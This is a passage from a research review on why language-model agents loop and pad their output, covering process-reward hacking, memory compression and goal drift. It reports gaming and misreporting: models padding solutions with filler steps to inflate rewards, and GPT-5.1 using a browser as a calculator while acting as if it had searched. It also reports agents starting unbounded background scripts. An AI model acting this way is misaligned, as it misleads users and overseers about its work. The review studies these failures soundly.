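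Kobayashi and colleagues caution that their environments were simple and propose studying reasoning in language models next. They cite evidence that language models plan ahead when writing rhyming poems, and an earlier finding that a model's hidden states carry some information about the next four tokens. Arghal and colleagues' probes also recovered several planned moves from a language model in a grid. These findings support the idea that language models represent upcoming steps, but they don't show that those steps form reusable options with their own stopping rules, like the ones Kobayashi and colleagues found in their grid and ant environments.

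### When every reasoning step pays

The simplest way to train a language model to solve maths problems is to give it a success reward for a correct final answer. Like the reward for opening the door, this comes only at the end, so researchers sometimes add process rewards from a second network that scores each reasoning step. If training adds up these scores, the model can increase its total reward by writing steps it doesn't need.

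*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The process reward model gave each step a score of at most 1. During training, the responses grew longer and filled with short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response, sensible steps such as finding a pattern scored above 0.9. Later steps containing only "ready" or "nothing" scored 0.12 and 0.13, but these still added to the total. It reached 146.42, so the response must have had well over 100 steps.

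Here the language model looped because a learned reward model gave it more reward for taking more steps. The loop did not come from a subgoal that the language model had learned and kept pursuing.

The way Gao and colleagues labelled their data may have contributed. For each step, another model wrote eight continuations, and the step was labelled correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. This label reflects the solution's chance of success from that step on, so it is closer to a value than to a reward. An empty step usually leaves that chance unchanged, so it can also get a good label. Adding up the scores counts the same chance of success again at every step, which resembles the confusion of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues analysed.

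Suppose a correct solution has three steps: setting up an equation, solving it and stating the answer. The steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a total of 2.6. If the model repeats the first step ten more times and each repeat scores 0.9, the total is 11.6. If the last step is wrong and scores only 0.1, the solution with ten repeats still gets 10.8. A correct answer earned 5 points in Gao and colleagues' main experiments, so the short correct solution would get 7.6, less than the padded wrong one.

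They proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score s and cuts off anything above zero:

r = min(s − η, 0)

An acceptable step then gets no reward, and a poor one gets a negative reward. The other correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no process reward. The three steps in the example then get 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The scores in the middle cancel, so the total always equals the first step's score.

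With η = 0.8, the process rewards add up as follows. The last column anticipates a different approach, which uses only the lowest score.

| Solution | Plain sum | Clip | Delta | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three steps | 2.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with ten repeats | 11.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, three steps | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, with ten repeats | 10.8 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

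Under Delta, all four totals are the same, so only the success reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The cancellation resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't give the same guarantee. Gao and colleagues prove that from any step before the last, the remaining process rewards add up to that step's own score. Training therefore credits a filler step with its own score plus any later success reward, but the final step with only the success reward. In theory, this leaves a small incentive to delay finishing. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because no score is then above zero.

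In practice, Delta was stable even without Clip. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, when the model always chose its most likely token:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Success only | 30.58% |
| Success and summed process rewards | 11.16% |
| Success and Clip | 30.30% |
| Success and Delta | 30.68% |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

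The figure for summed process rewards comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance fell sharply after that. Clip and Delta mostly eliminated this drop. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding both to the success reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 percentage points. These differences are small enough that one could reasonably use the success reward alone when answers can be checked reliably.

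Dividing the total by the number of steps doesn't reliably prevent padding. In the three-step example, the average score is 0.867, but adding ten repeats of the first step raises it to 0.892. Gao and colleagues added repeated steps to correct solutions and found that both this kind of normalisation and a length penalty could still favour the repetitive version. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes Clip and Delta among current techniques against repetition and excessive length.

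Another option is to reward improvement. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) measures how accuracy changes from one step to the next. If a step raises the average accuracy from 40% to 60%, it receives a reward of 0.2, and repeating it adds nothing unless accuracy rises again. Many useful steps don't change accuracy straight away, so the method looks a limited number of steps ahead and credits them with a reduced share of any later change. This helps reward useful preparation, but it could also reward filler written just before accuracy rises.

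### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Summing can fail in another way when the reward model gives negative scores to mistakes. Suppose the first two steps score 0.9 and 0.8 again, but the last is wrong and scores −0.5. The sums from each step to the end are 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5, so training will tend to encourage the first two steps and discourage the attempt to finish.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Stop Summation*, where their model learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it. They replaced the sum with the lowest score, because a single mistake can ruin an otherwise good solution. Every step up to the weakest one receives the weakest step's score, and steps after it receive 0. In the example, all three steps receive −0.5, so training discourages the whole failed attempt. The implementation approximates the minimum by giving much more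 weight to low scores.

With summed rewards, a model with 7 billion parameters collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, its average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. Adding a success reward for a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With weakest-step scoring, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best version averaged 49.3 using process rewards alone.

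This method removes the reward for repetition, since another good step can't raise the minimum. But another step can lower it, so the model may do best by writing very little. In the correct three-step solution, the weakest score is 0.8, while stopping after the first step gives 0.9. Cheng and colleagues saw an extreme version of this. At around training step 270, their model's process rewards rose while its accuracy dropped sharply, as it began to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. They explain that the reward model scored each step without information about whether anything would follow.

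A success reward counteracts this incentive, because an empty response can't earn the reward. Cheng and colleagues added correct answers for 800 of their roughly 8,000 problems. Training was then stable, and the average score rose from 49.3 to 53.3. However, almost all of the improvement came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The results are therefore stronger evidence of greater stability than of better reasoning in general.

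Repetition could still return through the success reward. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and trained a different 7-billion-parameter model. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses began to reach correct answers, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The success reward gave no bonus for repetition, but it reinforced everything in a successful response, including the repeated text. Giving these repetitive responses a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the detector missed.

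### A browser used as a calculator

Training can also reward an unnecessary action without producing a loop. OpenAI reports that a bug in the training of GPT-5.1, one of its chat models, rewarded superficial use of a web tool. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of the deceptive behaviour OpenAI found in the deployed model.

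Searching is often a useful intermediate step, since a model may need information it doesn't have. Adding two numbers in a browser looks like that step but doesn't serve its purpose. A hand-written bonus for picking up the key has a similar fault, because an agent can earn it even if the door is already open. OpenAI describes no repeated calls, so this isn't evidence of a loop. A bonus for every call could have led to one, but a bonus given once per response wouldn't reward a second call.

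In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues discuss this "calculator hacking" as a new form of reward hacking. Their method at OpenAI takes de-identified past conversations, has a new model write the next response, and checks the responses for misbehaviour. They report that the method would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release.

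The method was much less accurate at predicting how often a later model, GPT-5.4, would do the same thing. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as in how tools behave. Both figures rely on another model's judgement of each response, and both exclude business customers and OpenAI's coding product, where models may use tools in other ways.

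### Repetition over many turns

A maths solution is usually a single response, but an agent may need dozens of turns to complete a task. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows two loops from a language model agent that had already undergone reinforcement learning and was working in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one, the agent repeated an invalid command and received the same error message until it ran out of steps. In the other, it ignored what it had just observed when reasoning, and moved back and forth between a fridge and a microwave.

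These loops appear to be unrewarded, since repeating the command used up the agent's limited steps and brought it no closer to a reward for finishing. Dupty and colleagues attribute both loops to a mismatch between the agent's internal model of the environment and the environment itself. Lost history can cause similar behaviour even in a model without such training.

Training can nevertheless strengthen useless repetition. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each result with the group's average. If the reward depends only on the final result, every action in an attempt receives the same credit, whether or not it helped. An agent that types an invalid command five times and then completes the task can therefore become more likely to type that command again.

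In a 2025 project called RAGEN, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning could become repetitive during this kind of training, a failure they named the "Echo Trap". According to Dupty and colleagues' summary, the trap is linked to sudden changes in how much reward varies between attempts and to spikes in the size of the training updates. Variation matters in GRPO because it compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, each reward equals the average and the comparison provides no learning signal, even if the agent used the same empty reasoning every time. If seven succeed and one fails, GRPO's usual scaling gives each success about +0.4 and the failure about −2.6, so one unusual attempt can have a large effect on the update. RAGEN's remedies include filtering the attempts used for training and adding a critic.

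Dupty and colleagues instead penalise repetition directly. Their agent keeps a list of every observation in the current episode and loses a small amount of reward, γ (not the discount factor), whenever a new observation exactly matches one on the list. An episode of 30 observations that contains 12 distinct ones would incur 18 penalties. If all invalid commands return the same error message, the agent is penalised for every invalid command after the first, even if the commands are all different.

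The agent can avoid a penalty by seeking out new observations, but it can't earn a reward that way, so the method doesn't recreate the incentive that kept an agent watching animated flowers in *Pokémon Red*. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent alternatives in ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop, as well as fewer invalid and repeated actions. This is good evidence that changing the training signal can reduce some looping, even if the original signal didn't reward it.

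The penalty can also discourage sensible behaviour. In the key task, the agent may have to return through familiar cells after fetching the key. If its observations don't indicate that it is holding the key, each of those steps is penalised. Standing still would be penalised too, so the agent still has a reason to finish, but it might take a longer route through cells it hasn't seen. Exact matching can also miss loops in environments with varied text, where an agent could revisit the same situation many times without seeing the same sentence twice.

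ArCHer, a 2024 method for training language model agents hierarchically, learns the value of whole messages at an upper level and trains the choice of individual tokens at a lower one. According to Dupty and colleagues, it needs much less experience than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Its upper level evaluates messages rather than assigning discovered subgoals with their own pseudo-rewards, so it avoids one possible source of rewarded loops. Wrong value estimates could still cause a loop, such as the agent repeating a question that has already been answered. The gain in efficiency doesn't show how often this happens.

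## Why do language model agents loop?

A language model agent may keep repeating a useless command because it has lost the record of its first attempt, or because it has the record but doesn't use it. The next useful step may also be too hard for it, or the program that runs it may never make it stop. The best evidence is about memory, because researchers can delete one record from an agent's history and watch what it does next.

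### Repeated calls

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets back the same observation. Let xₜ be the call and observation at step t, ignoring differences in formatting. Step t is a looping action if

xₜ = xᵢ for some i < t

A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the percentage of such runs.

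In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the coordinates (3, 0) each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited. The second and third searches were looping actions. The agent marked the server later in the run.

By this definition, a single wasted call counts as looping, even if the agent recovers and finishes the task. Checking a file again doesn't count if the file has changed. Rewording a useless search doesn't count either, so the definition misses some unproductive repetition.

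The main experiments used CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. The agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and it had at most 30 turns per task. It looped in 29.0% of runs when its full history was available.

Long histories don't always fit into a model's context, the text it can take into account at once, so many agents compress them. In the standard setting here, once the history passed about 4,096 tokens, the program running the agent kept the task and the six most recent messages and replaced everything in between with a summary the model wrote. With this compression, the loop rate rose to 57.3%, and looping actions rose from 6.6% to 24.8% of all actions. Compressing at 2,048 tokens raised the loop rate further, to 64.7%.

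Much stronger models also looped more when their history was compressed. On tasks long enough to trigger compression, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. Its loop rate was about the same with its full history (44.0%) as with compression (43.7%), so something other than lost history must explain most of its loops.

### Deleting the record of an action

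A summary can lose the agent's plan, an important number or the record of a call, so the loop rates alone don't show which loss causes looping. To test the effect of losing the record, Chen and colleagues took 300 compressed histories, each ending just before the agent chose its next action. They made two versions of each, one with the most recent completed call and its result and one without. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Since the two versions differed only in that record, its absence caused the increase.

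This test covers only the latest call and the very next action. A second experiment looked at 150 moments when the compressed agent had actually looped, and rebuilt the context in six ways:

| What the context contained | Agent made the call |
|---|---|
| History before the agent first made the call | 73.7% |
| The same, with a note that the agent had proposed the call | 73.9% |
| The same, with a note that also stated the result | 29.0% |
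| History ending just after the first call | 4.9% |
| Full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| Full history without the record of the first call | 53.3% |

Knowing a call's result made the agent much less likely to repeat it, but having only proposed the call had no effect. The record reduced repetition most when it was recent. With the full history restored, the agent still repeated the call about one time in six.

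Better record-keeping would prevent only some of the loops. In 25.2% of compressed runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. The first figure is close to the 29.0% loop rate with full history, which suggests that compression adds loops to those already caused by the agent's failure to use its record.

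Summaries with an explicit ledger of past actions didn't help; the loop rate was 62.7%. Letting the agent retrieve old records lowered the rate to 42.7%. Chen and colleagues also tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still proposed a call it had already made, about as often as without the blocker.

### Training an agent on its own loops

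If an agent has a record and doesn't use it, further training may help. Chen and colleagues built training examples from the agent's own runs. They used each looping action as a bad example and the next different action that didn't loop as a good one. In the server task, the repeated search was the bad example and marking the server was the good one.

Direct preference optimisation, a method for training on pairs, then made the good action more likely relative to the bad one, given the same history. For Qwen3-8B they used 8,000 pairs, most of them from runs that had failed. The method needs no task reward and no judge, because the sequence of calls and observations is enough to identify a loop. All the results below are with compression:

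| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |

An agent can also avoid loops by giving up early. With a higher learning rate, Qwen3-8B looped in 0.7% of runs, but it stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved just 19.3% of tasks. In the main version, shorter runs don't explain all of the improvement, because the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1% even among steps 5 to 9 of the runs that got that far.

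Training seems to have discouraged repetition without teaching the agent how to recover. At 250 points where the agent had looped, the share of repeated calls fell from 15.6% to 6.0%. The agent still chose the recorded recovery about a fifth of the time, but it declared the task finished in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

### Do loops make agents fail?

Under compression, Qwen3-8B failed in 84.9% of runs with a loop and 67.7% of those without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 47.6% and 11.7%. Loops could well cause some of these failures, since each repeated call uses up one of a limited number of turns.

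But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure. An agent that can't find a way to proceed will probably take more steps, which gives it more chances to repeat itself, and it may fail even without looping. Removing the loop would then save time without producing a correct answer.

One comparison by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. With full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in tasks with an exact loop as in tasks without one, and 2.00 times as high in tasks where the agent repeated a call and got a new result. A repeated call that returns new information isn't wasted in the same way, so its link with failure more likely reflects long or difficult tasks.

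If looping caused the whole 17.2-point difference in Qwen3-8B's failure rates, then training, which cut the loop rate by 51.2 points, should roughly have raised success by about 8.8 points. Success rose by only 0.8 points. In the 164 tasks that the trained agent answered fastest, it solved 30.1% of runs in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained agent solved the same percentage in 13.0 steps. In those tasks, looping apparently slowed the agent down without reducing its success rate.

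The same calculation for Qwen3-14B predicts a gain of 7.1 points, and success rose by 7.2. Loops may do more harm to a model that is otherwise capable of solving the task. The close match doesn't prove this, because training also changed when the agent stopped, and the result for the trained 14B model comes from a single run through the test tasks.

### Failing to use feedback

*TIDE* (2026) compares 17 models in five environments with a stricter definition of a loop. The agent must return to an earlier state and then immediately repeat the same cycle of actions. If an agent picks up a key, puts it down, picks it up and puts it down, only the last two actions count as a loop. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that are such repeats, which is 50% in this example.

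In FrozenLake, a grid where the agent has to avoid holes on its way to a goal, 32.0% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions were loop actions. The agent can see the whole grid at every step and doesn't need its history to find a route, so lost memory is a poor explanation for these loops.

DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had loop ratios of 0.2% or less in all five environments. Within a family, larger models usually looped less, but Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct reached 37.7% in FrozenLake, more than the smaller model in its family. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce looping either. In WebShop, Phi-4 had a loop ratio of 2.6%, while its reasoning version had a ratio of 35.7%.

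*TIDE* attributes most loops to overconfidence, citing the lower entropy of the agent's action choices during loops. For example, a 98% preference for one of two actions has an entropy of about 0.10, compared with 0.69 for an even choice. An agent with such a strong preference will rarely try the other action, even after bad feedback.

Low entropy could also be a result of looping, because a model that has repeated itself several times may assign a higher probability to the next repetition. Measuring entropy on the first pass through a cycle would help distinguish cause from result. If entropy is already unusually low at that point and the action is wrong, overconfidence is a plausible cause.

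Computer-use agents can also loop simply because their clicks miss. In OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, clicks made up 50.7% of the loop actions of UI-TARS-72B-DPO. *TIDE* suggests that such agents often have trouble hitting the right part of the screen. An agent may identify the button to click and keep a record that its last click did nothing, but still miss again.

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) changed the feedback their agent received. The agent had to open a mechanical puzzle with four joints, where the position of one joint can block another. In simulation, the language model GPT-4o chose which joint to move and then received a description of the result. It had 20 moves.

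With accurate descriptions, the agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials and often repeated sequences of three or more moves. Zenkri and Brock then reversed each move's reported result with a fixed probability. When 40% of the reports were false, success rose to about 66%, and loops became about 26% less common. Performance fell again when more of the reports were false.

False reports give the agent no useful information about how the joints block each other. They probably helped by disrupting its routine, much as an occasional random choice freed the corridor agent that kept turning round between two subgoals. Zenkri and Brock ran 30 trials at each noise level. They changed the observations, not the loops directly, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from less looping, and they call loops only a candidate mechanism.

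### Repetition inside a chain of reasoning

An agent's reasoning can also loop before it takes any action. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long solutions to problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times.

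OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses when it always chose the most likely next token. It had learned by imitating solutions from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4% of its responses when it also chose tokens this way. A perfect imitator would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

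One way this can happen is that the model avoids a step it hasn't learned properly. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. Restating is always the same action, but the correct step depends on the problem. If the student can't tell which of n possible steps is correct, the best it can do in training is to assign these probabilities:

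| Action | Teacher | Student, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Restate a known fact | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Take the correct step | 0.70 | 0.70/5 = 0.14 |
| Take one particular wrong step | 0 | 0.14 |

A student that always picks the most likely action will restate the fact, return to the same point and restate it again, even though no reward encourages this loop. The teacher would move on immediately if it also always picked its most likely action.

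Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, lets the student escape the loop. In this example, it takes the correct step on 14% of its attempts, so it needs about seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for a perfect imitator sampling in the same way. Similarly, Pipis and colleagues found that real student models largely stopped looping at high temperature but still wrote much longer solutions than their teacher. The researchers also produced the effect in small transformers trained from scratch to find paths through a graph, using training data with the same 70% and 30% split.

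A model can also loop while taking steps that look productive. If several next steps are about equally good, small learning errors will bias the model towards one of them, and it will lean the same way when a similar choice comes up again. When asked to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, one model repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

As a model repeats a passage, its confidence in continuing the repetition grows. Pipis and colleagues treat this as strengthening loops that have other causes. In one case, they took the student's text from just before its final loop and had the teacher continue it. The teacher made substantial progress and didn't loop, so that text alone doesn't make every model loop. The teacher took over before the hard repetition began, so the test doesn't show whether it could have stopped repeating after that point.

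Sampling more randomly doesn't reliably reduce looping in agents that call tools. Raising Qwen3-8B's temperature to 0.7 in CodeGym increased its loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3%, although the model also solved slightly more tasks. If the record of a call is missing, repeating the call may look like a good choice at any temperature.

### Programs with no stopping rule

A language model produces one response at a time, and an ordinary program decides whether to call it again. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that could keep calling the model without limit. They scanned 6,549 public code repositories for agents. Their tool flagged 74 possible faults, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

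In one project, the program called the model again whenever the model's output included another tool call. Each web search added to the message history, which the program then sent back to the model. The program had no limit on calls or time, so only the model's output could end the process. Common agent frameworks offer such limits, but developers can leave them out, switch them off or put them in code that doesn't cover the loop.

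A missing limit allows a model to keep repeating itself, but something else has to cause the repetition. Similarly, an option whose policy walks into a wall will keep doing so if its termination probability is 0. The scan found places where endless repetition could happen, but didn't measure how often it does. The 47 projects are fewer than 1% of those scanned, but the method can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code.

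Stopping an agent as soon as it seems stuck can also lower the success rate. When Chen and colleagues ended CodeGym runs that triggered a detector for repeated actions, success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. Some of the stopped agents would presumably have recovered, like the one that eventually marked its server.

### Goals that agents write for themselves

When an agent summarises its history, it often restates its goals too, and it can introduce a mistake when it does. For example, an agent in the key task might write "the door is locked, find the key" after someone has opened the door. If it relies on that note, it may search for the key indefinitely, and a better memory wouldn't help because it would preserve the error.

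Google's 2025 technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes a problem like this in an agent playing *Pokémon*. False information about the game got into the agent's context, including its goals and summaries, and the agent could then keep pursuing impossible or irrelevant goals. The remedy is to correct or delete the false text. Restoring more of the history may help only if it contains evidence against the mistake.

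Some agents keep their goals in files that outlast a single conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, a chat server and persistent storage. The agents could edit their own instruction files, which the software loaded into their context on every turn. A timer prompted each agent to go through a checklist every 30 minutes, so an agent could return to the same goal repeatedly.

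In one attempt to make the agents loop, the researchers told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. The conversation went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

The instruction to keep replying explains why the conversation didn't end, but the agents set the goal of creating a coordination protocol themselves. Their messages changed as the project developed, so this was more an unbounded activity than a strict loop.

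In another attempt, Ash had to record the time of its last check in a file and monitor that same file for changes. It started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. The repetition was now happening in ordinary software instead of the language model, so it would have continued even if the model never ran again.

Other details from Shapira and colleagues are evidence against the idea that agents constantly invent goals and get stuck on them. When they asked Ash to keep checking for modified files until nothing had changed, it stopped after a few minutes. The agents rarely used their checklists to pursue long projects unless someone told them to. The study began with a false alarm, when the agents' owner shut Flux down because it seemed caught in an endless exchange. It later emerged that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

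An agent can also abandon the goal it was given without writing down a new one. Researchers call this goal drift: the agent's behaviour departs from the goal in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested this in a stock-trading simulation where agents had to maximise a fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too.

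The same paper warns that an agent may mistake an instrumental goal for its main one. For example, an agent doing a research project might treat the literature review as the whole job and keep finding papers to read without ever starting the research. A detector for exact repeats would miss this loop because each paper is new.

Agents may drift from their original goal because it gets further away as the context fills up. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, tested this with agents that first spend a phase working on an instrumental goal. One version replaced that phase with a message repeating a single token, which kept the distance but removed the agent's earlier behaviour. Another kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. Drift was lower in the first version and higher in the second, so the researchers concluded that matching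 earlier patterns matters more than distance.

Neither study of drift measured loops, but pattern-matching could help sustain a loop, because an agent that has made the same call five times has a history full of that call. Pipis and colleagues describe growing confidence in repeated text, which may be a related effect.

Anyone with access to a goal held in text can read and change it. Deleting it takes effect at once, and copying it into another agent's context can pass the goal on, as the inherited drift shows. A goal learned in a network's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, remains even when the context is empty, and removing it takes further training or a change inside the network. The keys-and-chests agent had no written notes, so its attraction to surplus keys must have come from its weights.

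Starting a fresh session without the old notes is a simple way to test whether the looping comes from the text or the weights. If the agent no longer searches for the key, the text was at least necessary. If it still searches for it in building after building, the tendency probably lies in the weights. Most real cases will involve both, since an agent's weights determine how text affects it. For example, given the same histories, the trained version of Qwen3-8B repeated itself much less often than the original.

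### Three tests of cause

To find out why a particular agent loops, a researcher can restore its memory, examine its training signal, or change the subgoal it represents internally.

Restoring memory is the easiest test, and Chen and colleagues have largely done it. They kept the record of the earlier call at the moments when the agent had looped, and this prevented most repeats. Missing memory therefore explains a large part of the repeats, but not all. The test measured only the next action, so it doesn't show whether an agent with its memory restored would finish the task.

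More history can also make an agent perform worse. *TIDE* compared agents with and without access to their earlier steps, scoring them by the average share of tasks solved over the allowed turns. In FrozenLake, Phi-4-reasoning scored 48.8 with its history and 70.7 without it. The comparison didn't include loop ratios, but it means a change in performance after restoring memory isn't enough to establish the cause of a loop.

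Checking the training signal requires a record of what earned reward. Gao and colleagues had such a record. Summed process rewards led their model to pad its solutions, and changing the rewards largely removed the problem. The training data for Pipis and colleagues' graph models are also known. Training gave the models credit for predicting a restart 30% of the time, as the data required, but not for restarting forever.

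The cause of looping is less clear for the agents in CodeGym. Penalising each looping action during reinforcement learning cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 15.0%. This shows that a penalty can suppress looping, but not that rewards in the model's original training encouraged it. To find out, researchers would need to examine those rewards or train comparable models with and without the suspected reward.

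The third test addresses learned subgoals most directly. A researcher would use a probe to find the agent's current aim in its activations, then change that aim while leaving the text and the stored history unchanged. If the agent is going back and forth between a fridge and a microwave, replacing an internal aim such as "check the fridge" should send it somewhere else. The test also needs a random change of the same size as a control, because almost any disturbance may break a loop, as the false reports did in the mechanical puzzle.

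Chen and colleagues changed the agent's history and its weights but didn't identify any subgoal inside the network, so they didn't run this test. Kobayashi and colleagues did switch internal subgoals in small models that predict actions, but those models weren't looping. Editing a written goal is a simpler version of the test that needs no access to the network, but it can only reveal the influence of the text. It would be strong evidence that a learned subgoal was sustaining a loop if the loop had never earned reward, continued with memory restored, and stopped when a researcher changed the internal subgoal but not after a random change.
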